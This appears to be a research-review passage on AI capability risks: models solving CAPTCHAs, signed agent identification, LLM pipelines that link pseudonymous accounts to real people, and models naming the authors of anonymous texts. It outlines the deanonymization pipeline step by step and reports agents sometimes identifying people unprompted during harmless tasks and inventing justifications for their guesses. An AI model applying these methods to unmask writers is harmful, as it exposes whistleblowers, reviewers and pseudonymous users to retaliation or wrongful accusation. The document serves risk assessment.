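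But each specialised solver learns only one type of puzzle, and Teoh and colleagues point out that the company supplying the CAPTCHA can switch to another type at very low cost. A general model weakens this defence because it can attempt a puzzle it has never seen.

But attackers could already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so they did not have to wait for AI to handle a new type. Services such as 2Captcha pay workers to solve CAPTCHAs for customers, and anyone can join as a worker. Teoh and colleagues did so and had Halligan, their AI solver, do the tasks. They received 26 types of CAPTCHA from nine suppliers, and 17 of those types came from suppliers missing from their benchmark.

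Running o3 through the 20 types of puzzle in *Open CaptchaWorld* cost $66.40, or about $8 for each puzzle solved, which would be far too expensive for a spammer. Later in 2025, *COGNITION* tested seven models on 18 types of real CAPTCHA and found that they reliably solved those that mainly require recognition, at a cost and speed similar to a person's. Spammers also do not need human accuracy, because they can often request another puzzle after failing one.

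The skill therefore adds a modest hazard. Professional operations can get some puzzles solved more cheaply. The larger change is for people who would never have hired a solving service, because an AI agent they set to work on a website may get past a CAPTCHA along the way. Whether that counts as harm depends on the task. Luo, Li and colleagues argue that agents must learn to solve CAPTCHAs to shop or fill in forms for their users, so some developers want the skill that OpenAI listed as a security risk.

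### Identifying agents instead of testing for people

Websites can still make puzzles harder for models. *VIPER Strike* found that varying the wording of a question without changing its meaning measurably reduced its solver's success. But any such change must also leave the puzzle easy for people.

Another approach is to let honest agents identify themselves. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a scheme called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The signature that Willison recorded covered the site's name and the page requested, and it expired after an hour, which makes it hard for an impostor to copy and reuse. The website can then decide whether to admit that agent, without guessing whether it is a person. OpenAI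 says that some hosting and security companies already verify its agent's signatures automatically.

The scheme doesn't stop spammers from running bots that send unsigned requests. Human visitors' requests are unsigned too, so the website still has to tell the two apart. A valid signature identifies the company that runs an agent but not the user who instructs it, so much depends on what the company lets its agent do. OpenAI says that its cloud browser, which signs its requests, could not log in to websites or complete payments at launch.

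## Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

Many people write online under a pseudonym, a made-up name they keep from one post to the next. They may use it to ask about an illness, complain about an employer or criticise a government. Deanonymization means finding the real person behind such an account. It is hazardous because it lets a stalker, employer or police force connect everything the account has posted to that person.

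Detectives have long been able to identify the person behind a pseudonymous account by collecting small clues from the posts and looking for someone who fits them all. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., February 2026) showed that language models already on sale to the public could do this automatically for a few dollars per account. The work has two parts, inferring facts about the writer and matching those facts to a person.

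### Personal details in ordinary posts

People can reveal personal details in their posts without stating them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about waiting for "a hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the user was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

To measure the skill, Staab and colleagues read the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. This took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile. Nine models then read the same comments and made up to three guesses about each detail. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that agreed with the researchers 85.5% of the time and at least one matching guess 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and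 least accurate on income (63%), and its accuracy on location was 86%. The researchers estimate that using a model costs a hundredth as much as human labelling and takes 1/240 of the time.

The answer key was the researchers' own judgements, which no Reddit user had confirmed. The score therefore measures agreement with careful human readers and cannot show that GPT-4 is better than they are. Unlike the models, the readers could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases.

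Staab and colleagues contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta before publishing in October 2023. These developers therefore knew about the first part of the skill more than two years before Lermen and colleagues reported on the full skill.

A few such details can be enough to single someone out. Lermen and colleagues cite the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, sex and date of birth together are unique for 87% of people in the United States. But an attacker who knows these details still has to find a named person who matches them.

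### Matching records before language models

Computers could already do the matching when the data came in neat tables. In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names, leaving only the ratings and their dates. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that anyone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that subscriber's full record.

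Their program compares the known ratings with every record in the table. It adds points to a record's score for each film whose rating and date are close to the known ones. A film's weight is 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 50 ratings counts about three times as much as one with 100,000. The program reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so without this check the program might have picked a stranger's record when the right one was missing.

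An attacker could single out 99% of the records with eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. In these tests, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the ratings the attacker was assumed to know from the Netflix records themselves. They also tried to match a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film website, to Netflix records and found matches for two. The matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidates, so coincidence is very unlikely, but the researchers could not confirm the matches.

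This method needs structured data, meaning a table with the same columns for everyone. It can compare two ratings of the same film, but it can't use a mention of hook turns unless the table has a column for that. To use the method on forum posts, a programmer would have to think of every useful kind of clue in advance and then extract each one from millions of comments. Language models remove this obstacle because they can read any text and describe its writer.

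AI agents may also be better than classical matching programs at the original Netflix problem. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a version of it with very little information about each person. The agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching program.

### Four steps from posts to a person

One test by Lermen and colleagues started with 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people publish their careers under their real names. The task was to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

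In the first step, extraction, a model reads an account's posts and summarises what they reveal about the writer, such as jobs, places and interests. In a similar test on Reddit, one model discarded comments that revealed nothing new, and another listed traits that were distinctive and likely to last, such as a profession or an unusual hobby.

The second step is to search. A model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A computer can quickly compare these lists and pick the 100 most similar accounts out of 89,000. In the Reddit test, the right account came first about 60% of the time and was among the top 15 about 80% of the time.

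Next, a cheap model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely account, or none. A more capable model then checks that match for details that agree or conflict. This keeps costs down because the expensive model checks only one match per person.

In the last step, calibration, the model gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker ignores matches below a chosen threshold. Researchers measure the result by precision, the share of guesses that are right, and recall, the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. If 100 people each have an account in the pool and the attacker makes 50 guesses, 45 of them right, precision is 90% and recall is 45%. A higher threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because the attacker discards some correct guesses along with the wrong ones.

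### What the matching tests found

Lermen and colleagues ran three matching tests and compared the models with a version of the Netflix method adapted to each. The percentages below are recall:

| Test | People sought | Accounts searched | Netflix method at 99% precision | Models at 99% precision | Models at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
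| Reddit users' earlier and later comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |
| Reddit users in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |

In the second test, the researchers split each user's comments into two periods at least a year apart and treated each period's comments as a separate account. In the third, they treated a user's comments in the largest film forum as one account and those in five smaller film forums as another.

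The older method had much less information in the first two tests. For Hacker News, it used a checklist of 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages. For the earlier and later Reddit comments, it used only a record of which forums each person had used. The large gaps between the methods in these tests therefore mainly reflect the identifying information that a table leaves out. The film test is a fairer comparison of the matching itself, because both methods started from the same film titles, estimated ratings and dates.

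The models did poorly on the film forums because they were given only opinions about films, and 48% of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for these users and 48.1% for those with ten or more films in common. People who post more are much easier to match, even if they write only about films.

In the LinkedIn test, most of the improvement came from the reasoning step. At 99% precision, searching by embeddings alone found 4.4% of the people. Adding the reasoning step raised this to 36.0% with the checking model set to low effort and 45.1% at high effort. The low setting limits how long the model works on a problem before answering. At 90% precision, extra effort made no clear difference. In the film test, extra effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5%.

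The 45.1% recall figure is uncertain because it rests on about 445 correct matches and only about four wrong ones. One or two more high-confidence errors could force the attacker to set a much higher threshold. In a separate experiment on pool size, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of only 33.0%, also at 99% precision, for apparently the same attack on the same 89,000 accounts.

Larger pools contain more people who resemble the target. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. The line the researchers fitted to these results drops by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. Extending it to a million accounts gives a recall of about 45%, but they did not test a pool that large.

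### Searching the open web

Attackers often have no list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues therefore also gave summaries of accounts to an AI agent that could search the web, and asked it to identify their owners. So that they could check its answers, they chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the summaries, but left details such as employers, universities and home towns.

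The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess about the others, so its recall was 67% and its precision 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The agent did less well in two small tests on Reddit. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics and misidentified 5. Among 36 people who had discussed their careers, it correctly identified 9 and misidentified 1.

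An agent may also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked people to their records during harmless tasks, though they did so more often when asked.

### Scientists in Anthropic's interviews

The Hacker News users had never really been anonymous. A more realistic test became possible in December 2025, when Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. An AI interviewer had asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project.

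In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had an agent search the web for publications that fitted their descriptions. The agent found the work of six of the scientists. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a team.

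Li contacted Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li doubts that participants understood the risk. The script for the general workforce interviews, for example, included a promise that nothing people said would be "personally attributed" to them.

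Lermen and colleagues tried their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It gave names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct.

Neither team had confirmed identities to check its matches against. Li's model gave seven matches a high confidence rating, but Li rejected one after reading the transcript because the project described was probably still under review. Lermen and colleagues rejected two names because details in the transcripts contradicted the academics' profiles. Such checks catch contradictions, but they could miss a wrong match to a colleague who worked on the same project and fits the description equally well.

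In October 2026, Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. They accepted a name only if the agent produced it in at least three of four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4% of the interviewees. This rule removes lucky guesses, but it can still accept a wrong name if the model repeats the same mistake.

Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They had a model write 822 imitation interviews based on facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. In the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of the claims that the model marked as high-confidence were correct. Success depended heavily on occupation. On average, the set-ups confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, perhaps because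 a professor's employer, field and publications are easy to look up and together point to one person.

### When most people cannot be found

Almost all of these tests favour the attacker because every target can be found. All 338 Hacker News users, for example, had a LinkedIn profile. A real attacker will also try many accounts whose owners have left nothing on the web to match them to, and may name the wrong person for any of them.

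If an attacker ran the agent on 3,380 accounts and only one owner in ten could be found, the agent would still correctly name 226 of the 338 findable people. If it made wrong guesses at the same rate as before, 25 for every 338 accounts, it would also give 250 wrong names. Its precision would fall from 90% to 226/(226 + 250), or about 47%, only because a smaller share of the owners could be found.

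This calculation may still overstate the agent's precision. In the original test, the agent correctly named two-thirds of the people, which left only about 112 cases where it could give a wrong name. It did so in 25 of them, or 22%. At the same rate for people who cannot be found, it would give about 700 wrong names in total, and its precision would be about 24%.

Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this effect:

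Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match, and TPR is the recall. FMR is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker names the wrong person, and FPIR is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker names anyone. The first example above uses π = 0.1, TPR = 0.67, and FMR = FPIR = 0.074.

The researchers applied the formula to their test on earlier and later Reddit comments, after adding 5,000 people who had no matching account. They report that an attacker can keep precision at 90% and still find at least 9% of the people who have a matching account, even if only one target in 10,000 has one. Unlike the agent in the example, which had a fixed error rate, this attacker can raise the threshold until wrong names become rare, but may then miss up to nine in ten of the people who have a match.

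However, the test was too small to support the claim about one in 10,000. At those odds, 90% precision and 9% recall mean the attacker can wrongly name someone for at most about one in a million people with no match. The test had only 5,000 such people, so even one mistake would have been far too many, and the estimate must come from a threshold at which the attack made none. Making no mistakes in 5,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate only about 1.5% of the names would be right. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. The result is much better supported when one target in ten has a match, because the same error rate would then make only about 6% of the names wrong.

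How much a wrong name matters depends on the attacker. Someone looking for one particular person can check the answer by hand, but an attacker who sends threats to everyone on a long list may not, and would then harm people who didn't write the posts.

### Test users who had named themselves

Recall is probably also lower outside these tests. The Hacker News users were comfortable linking their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to hide where they worked or lived when they wrote their posts. The links were removed only afterwards. Lermen and colleagues say these accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. The Reddit accounts they split in two have a different bias, since someone who keeps two accounts for separate purposes may write about different things in each.

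The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for real accounts even if recall does not. This is plausible, but precision would still not hold, as the one-in-ten example shows.

Wen and Li's results give a rough idea of how much the choice of people matters. Their best set-ups identified nearly half of the people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, while their search of Anthropic's real interviews produced accepted names for only 3.4%. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the search of the real interviews used a smaller model and accepted only names that came up repeatedly. But the imitation interviews also included only people with public pages about their work, many of them journalists, film-makers and company founders.

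### Lower cost or greater skill

Lermen and colleagues argue that models threaten pseudonyms mainly by making deanonymization cheaper, since the models use clues a skilled investigator would also notice. If so, the people most affected are those nobody would have paid a detective to find. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) drew the same conclusion and suggested little had changed for "high-value targets", who already had to be careful about what they revealed.

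The explanation fits Staab and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 mostly reached the same conclusions as human readers for a hundredth of the cost. But neither study measured how well professional investigators do at the whole task. Lermen and colleagues say their agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, but they did not give the 338 accounts to any investigators for comparison.

A lower cost also makes new kinds of attack possible at a large enough scale. Comparing 987 LinkedIn profiles with 89,000 accounts involves about 88 million pairs, which no team of people could read. A model can start with a whole forum and pick out whoever is easiest to identify, whereas a detective starts with one person and looks for clues.

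Models can also draw on more knowledge than any investigator remembers. In the imitation interviews, three models with downloadable weights named the right person 15% to 28% of the time without searching the web. They could do this from biographical facts alone, without relying on the writer's style. Even with web access, two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, often searched for the right name before any search result had mentioned it. When Wen and Li reran these cases without web access, the models still got about 80% of them right, so the searches had mostly confirmed names the models already had.

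Memory may also have helped in the earlier tests, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in most models' training data. Lermen and colleagues reply that extra reasoning effort improved the results, so memory cannot be the whole explanation. This is reasonable, although extra effort may also help a model use what it remembers.

For most people who use a pseudonym, the low cost of an attempt matters more than whether a model is smarter than a detective. If an attacker tried to identify the people in 10,000 interviews like Anthropic's and succeeded at the same 3.4% rate, they would get about 340 names. At Li's price of under 50 cents per attempt, this would cost less than $5,000.

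## Naming the writer of a single text

A user can paste an unsigned text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. In 2026, several models began to correctly name writers who had a lot of writing online, even when the text had never been public. An angry author could use this to unmask an anonymous peer reviewer, and a company could use it to look for a whistleblower.

Unlike in account matching, the model gets only one text, with no list of possible writers, no samples of anyone's writing and no web access. It has to identify the writer from the text and the information already in its weights.

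### From comparing samples to recognising a writer

Stylometry identifies writers by measurable habits of style, and it normally starts with a list of possible writers. In the classic case, Mosteller and Wallace (1964) studied essays in *The Federalist* that either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison could have written. They compared how often each man used ordinary words.

Burrows' Delta, a well-known later method, turns such comparisons into a single distance. It counts how often each writer uses the most common words and converts each count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The distance between writers A and B is the average gap between their scores:

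Δ(A, B) = (1/n) · Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here n is the number of words counted and zᵢ(A) is A's score for word i. The suspect closest to the unsigned text is the best match. The method needs a writing sample from every suspect, and some suspect will always be closest, even if the real writer is not among them.

Other researchers used content as well as style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 study by Hill and Provost that identified who wrote a paper 40% to 45% of the time from its citations alone. Later systems reached 73% using both text and references. By 2025, language models could recognise famous authors from the text alone, but they struggled with less famous ones.

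A language model can name a writer without being given samples of their work, possibly because its training data already included some. Text on the web often appears beside a name or username, so learning which phrases and subjects go with which name helps a model predict the next token. When an unsigned text has the same features, the name that goes with them can then be a likely answer. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading models.

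### How Kelsey Piper found the skill

Kelsey Piper, whose beach photo had made o3's geolocation famous, kept a set of private tests for new models. In one, she pasted in her unpublished writing and asked who wrote it. On 17 April 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, she announced that a model had finally passed. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus 4.7 Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reproduces her post. She wrote that earlier models had generally given "flattering wrong answers".

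Her post described a test with 1,000 words, but she soon found that Claude needed far fewer. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she listed the names that three chatbots gave for different kinds of writing:

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a political column (125 words) | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
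| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | not given |
| University application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not given |

A week earlier, the previous version of Claude had attributed the film review to another writer, Elizabeth Sandifer.

Piper had turned off the chatbot's memory and used incognito mode. To check that Claude was not reading her account details anyway, she asked a friend to repeat the test on his computer, and she also ran it through the API. Claude named her both times. One of her readers found that chatbot settings could affect the answer. At first, Claude kept giving him other names, most of them from a list of writers in his settings. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

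These controls rule out account details but not clues in the text. Piper points out that a political column narrows the range of likely writers and that her application essay mentions competitive debating. Another reader suggested that Claude had learned from its training data that Piper often plays this guessing game, which would make her a good guess for any text that sounded a little like her. Her tests cannot rule this out, because she wrote nearly all the texts she tried.

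Claude could not identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their real names. With one friend's permission, Piper tried messages from a private channel on Discord, a chat service. Claude instead named Piper and another close friend of the writer, both of whom were in the channel. Given more passages, it named more of their mutual friends, and it mistook a second friend for yet another. Piper thinks friends pick up each other's stylistic habits, though they also tend to write about the same things.

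Other people who tried the test had mixed results. The journalist Tom Chivers repeated it successfully with a passage from his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). This is weaker evidence, since Claude may have seen the book in training. One blogger found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all identified him from three short pieces of his unpublished writing, so the skill was not unique to Opus 4.7. None identified him from his 2003 university application drafts. Another person had four successes and four failures, and thought the subject matter explained the successes.

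Piper also asked the models to justify their answers, and the reasons were often nonsense. Claude supported its guess about the film review by claiming that effective altruists, a group Piper is associated with, famously love the film *To Be or Not to Be*, which she doubts. ChatGPT claimed that her application essay clearly came from somebody who would grow up to explain complex policy. Piper suspects that the models respond to slight habits in the prose and make up their explanations afterwards. She has no direct evidence that they respond to such habits, but reasons that could not have singled her out probably don't explain how the models identified her.

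### A test on thousands of texts

In November 2026, Desai and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, reported a test on 18,677 texts. They used private or very recent texts so that the models could not rely on memorized answers.

The largest group came from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers anonymously review each other's papers. Hal Daumé III, who co-wrote the paper, had helped run the conference in 2020 and still had 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. With approval from his university's ethics board, he ran this part of the study alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

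The researchers removed bylines, affiliations and other direct clues from the texts. They prompted the model to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, give its best guess even if it was unsure, and state its confidence.

In an early trial, the account holder had written the text, and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, quoted their email address while naming them as the writer. This is the same kind of leak as the location that ChatGPT passed to o3. Because of it, the testers ran almost all the tests through APIs.

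The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person:

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| New papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
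| New short stories and novel extracts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| New published reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

For papers, naming any one author counted as correct. The ICML figures also allow abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names. With exact matching, Fable's score falls from 55.4% to 50.1%.

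In *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, the Chinese technology journalist 一水 (2026) gave the same ICML percentages and wrote that the researchers had merely asked Claude who wrote each review. The main prompt was much longer, but a short question worked nearly as well. In a sample of 500 published reviews, Fable named 128 reviewers correctly with the short question and 134 with the long prompt. On 500 Reddit comments, the totals were 157 and 181. An attacker therefore needs no special skill at writing prompts. The attack is also cheap. The researchers estimate that their tests on human writers cost about $2,700, or roughly three cents per answer, excluding some side experiments.

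The ICML result is the strongest in the table because it covers thousands of people. A random guess among the 3,342 reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the models had to work without the list. But each review shows that its writer is a machine-learning researcher, a far smaller group than everyone who writes online.

The 398 other private reviews came from only six people, four of whom co-wrote the study. The two most senior reviewers wrote 174 of the 266 ordinary reviews, and Opus 5.5 identified them 66% of the time, compared with 23% for the other four. Fable's 56% is therefore weak evidence of how often it would identify a typical reviewer.

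Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 published reviews as written by AI. Fable named the reviewer for only 3.5% of these, compared with 39.3% of the rest. It did best on the 90 reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, naming the reviewer for 78% of them.

Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable identified the writer of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words, so Claude's success with 125 words of Piper's writing is unlikely to be typical.

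For the Reddit test, the researchers took comments of at least 200 words from 32 forums and asked for each writer's username. Fable got 79% right in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest this may be because AI developers train their models on more programming discussions. Fable's overall accuracy of 31.1% overstates the risk to an average user because active users wrote more of the comments. It is 24.1% when every user counts equally.

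A username shown beside a comment is already public. The harm would come if someone posted from a throwaway account and a model named their main one. Desai and colleagues did not test this, and people may write differently on an account they use to hide their identity. The Reddit result shows that models can recognise people who are not famous, but it doesn't measure how often models could identify someone trying to stay anonymous.

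Fable came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and named the writer correctly nearly twice as often on Reddit text. Fable's default setting allowed it more reasoning than Opus's did, but this probably explains little of the gap, because moving Opus from medium to high effort raised its accuracy only from 55.5% to 56.0% on accounts it knew.

### How familiar the model is with the writer

The best predictor of success is how much the model has learned about the writer. On Reddit, Fable named the writers of 2% of comments by people who had posted nothing in that forum over an earlier 12-month period, 13% for those with up to 50 posts and comments, and 69% for those with more than 500. It recognised 4% of stories by authors with no profile on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, and all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings.

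Desai and colleagues also measured familiarity by giving a model only a person's name or username and asking it to rate its knowledge of them from 0 to 3. They averaged two ratings for each person. On the ICML reviews, Fable correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0.

For Opus 5.5, these ratings separated the Reddit accounts it could identify from the others better than their posting records did. In a random pair of one identified and one unidentified account, the identified one has the higher rating about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. With posting activity instead of ratings, the figure is 78%. One model's ratings also predict another's success. Gemini 4 Argon correctly named who wrote 53% of the stories by people Opus rated as known, but less than 1% of the others. The ratings seem to reflect how much of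 a person's writing is available to train on, rather than a quirk of one model.

Figures for "familiar" writers depend heavily on the cutoff for familiarity. Opus correctly named the writer for 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar. The figure is 56% if everyone with an average familiarity rating of at least 1.5 is included.

Accounts with low ratings can still be identified. Of Argon's 126 correct identifications on Reddit, 70 were of accounts it had rated below 1.5. One blogger who repeated Piper's test also reported that Claude reliably named him from his writing, even though it responded that it did not know who he was.

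Another experiment supports the idea that the weights contain something like a profile of each familiar writer. The researchers gave Opus the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, had it write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written them. Opus had rated 166 of the accounts as familiar and also recognised them from real comments. It named the intended person from at least one imitation for 45% of these accounts, and for none of the 149 that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. Opus was judging its own work, so the imitations might not fool a human reader, but the result suggests that a model could also help someone impersonate a writer it recognises.

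Extra reasoning helps most with people the model knows only slightly. The researchers tested this on 442 Reddit comments at several effort settings. Fable's accuracy was as follows:

| Fable's familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
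| Very familiar | 88.1% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

For the slightly familiar accounts, the paper's text gives a rise from 8.4% to 44.2% instead. That increase equals the paired gain in the paper's table, so these figures probably cover only the comments that Fable answered at both settings. Either way, the group has only 19 accounts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Extra reasoning similarly helps models recall rare facts more than common ones.

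A person can delete old posts, but this does not remove what existing models have learned from them.

### Style or topic

A correct name does not prove that the model recognised a style. It may simply know who works on the subject.

Desai and colleagues checked this with 34 new papers that Pangram classified as human-written. When they gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked for one senior and one junior researcher working on the problem, it named an author of 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, it named an author of 53%, and with the full text, 76%. The researchers conclude that the full text is necessary, but the title and abstract, which show the field, were enough for 70% of the full-text score. The rest of a paper also shows more than style, including which datasets, methods and earlier papers the authors use.

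Topic explains much less for reviews, because many people could review any one paper. Opus named the reviewer correctly 2.0% of the time when given the paper's title and abstract, and 28.4% of the time when given the review itself.

A review's content can reveal who wrote it, most of all when it cites the reviewer's own work. Only 106 of the 1,559 published reviews contained such a citation. Fable correctly named the reviewer for 80% of these and 17% of the others, so about a quarter of its correct answers came from this 7% of reviews. The researchers did not run the same check on the ICML reviews because it would have required new ethical approval, so nobody knows how much of the 55.4% comes from such citations.

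The models mention both kinds of clue in their explanations. Fable identified Joyce Carol Oates as the author of a new story from its theme, sentence fragments, sentences beginning with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. It identified a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* from the reviewer's mention of being a wellbeing researcher, specialist view about income and happiness, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax.

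Piper's experience is a reason not to rely on these accounts. The researchers had Argon check factual claims in explanations from four models, including itself, and it found support for 95.9% of the claims it could assess. This suggests that the models seldom invented facts about the people they named, but it does not show that those facts led them to the name.

Rewriting gives better evidence, because it changes the style and is supposed to leave the content alone. The researchers had Argon rewrite each text twice to hide its author's style, then asked Opus to name the author again:

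| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share of accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 81% |
| Published reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |

Opus seems to identify who wrote a paper almost entirely from its content, which fits the test with titles and abstracts. Wording matters more in comments and reviews. The large drop for private reviews may be unusual, since two people wrote most of them. The rewriting also probably left some of the style in place and removed a few details that helped identify the writer.

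A writer who wants to stay anonymous can ask a chatbot to disguise a text. This may hide the writer's turns of phrase, but it will not help much if few other people could have made the same argument.

### When the model names the wrong person

The prompt required a name even when the model was unsure, so most of the names were wrong. A careful user could consider only the confident answers. On the public texts, Fable stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of these were correct. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of all its answers.

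Out of 1,000 such texts, Fable would therefore give about 250 answers with at least 25% confidence, and about 217 of those would be right. Only about 53 of the other 750 would be right. The threshold is useful for Fable, but not for every model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 72% of its answers with at least 25% confidence, and only 7% of those were correct.

As in account matching, the share of correct names falls when few of the writers can be found. If a company used Fable to check 1,000 anonymous comments by employees who had published almost nothing, and Fable made confident mistakes at the same rate as before, it would again produce about 33 wrong names but hardly any right ones.

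Asking repeatedly does not solve the problem. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 1,240 Reddit comments five times each. It gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers were correct. Someone who trusted every answer that came up all five times would have named the wrong person in up to 23% of cases. The true figure may be slightly lower, because a few of the repeated answers may have said only that the writer was anonymous.

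Wrong names can also be believable. When Claude failed to identify Piper's friend, it named other members of the same private channel. An accuser who already suspected that group would probably take the wrong name as confirmation.

Someone wrongly accused of writing a text may find it hard to clear their name. If an author whose paper was rejected blames the wrong person for the review, that person can prove their innocence only if the conference reveals who wrote it, which would break the promise of anonymity. Meanwhile, retaliation could damage their career, since academics often depend on each other's judgements for jobs and funding.

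When Fable refused to name someone, it most often cited the risk of misidentification, but refusals depended heavily on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the API.

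## What prompts, tools and extra computing add after release

A test score depends on both the model and the set-up testers put around it. For example, GPT-5-mini located more than twice as many photos to within 1 km once it had web search and a step-by-step method, although its weights had not changed.

A model's score from before release is a lower bound on what people can make it do. The developer's testers try some set-ups and report the best result. Users can copy the set-up that produced it or build others, so their best result should be at least as good. They also have more time, and better methods keep appearing after the tests end.

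This reasoning assumes that the test was fair. A score can overstate what users would achieve if the answers were in the model's training data, or if testers gave the model help that users wouldn't have, such as telling it when an answer was correct.

### Five ways to get better results

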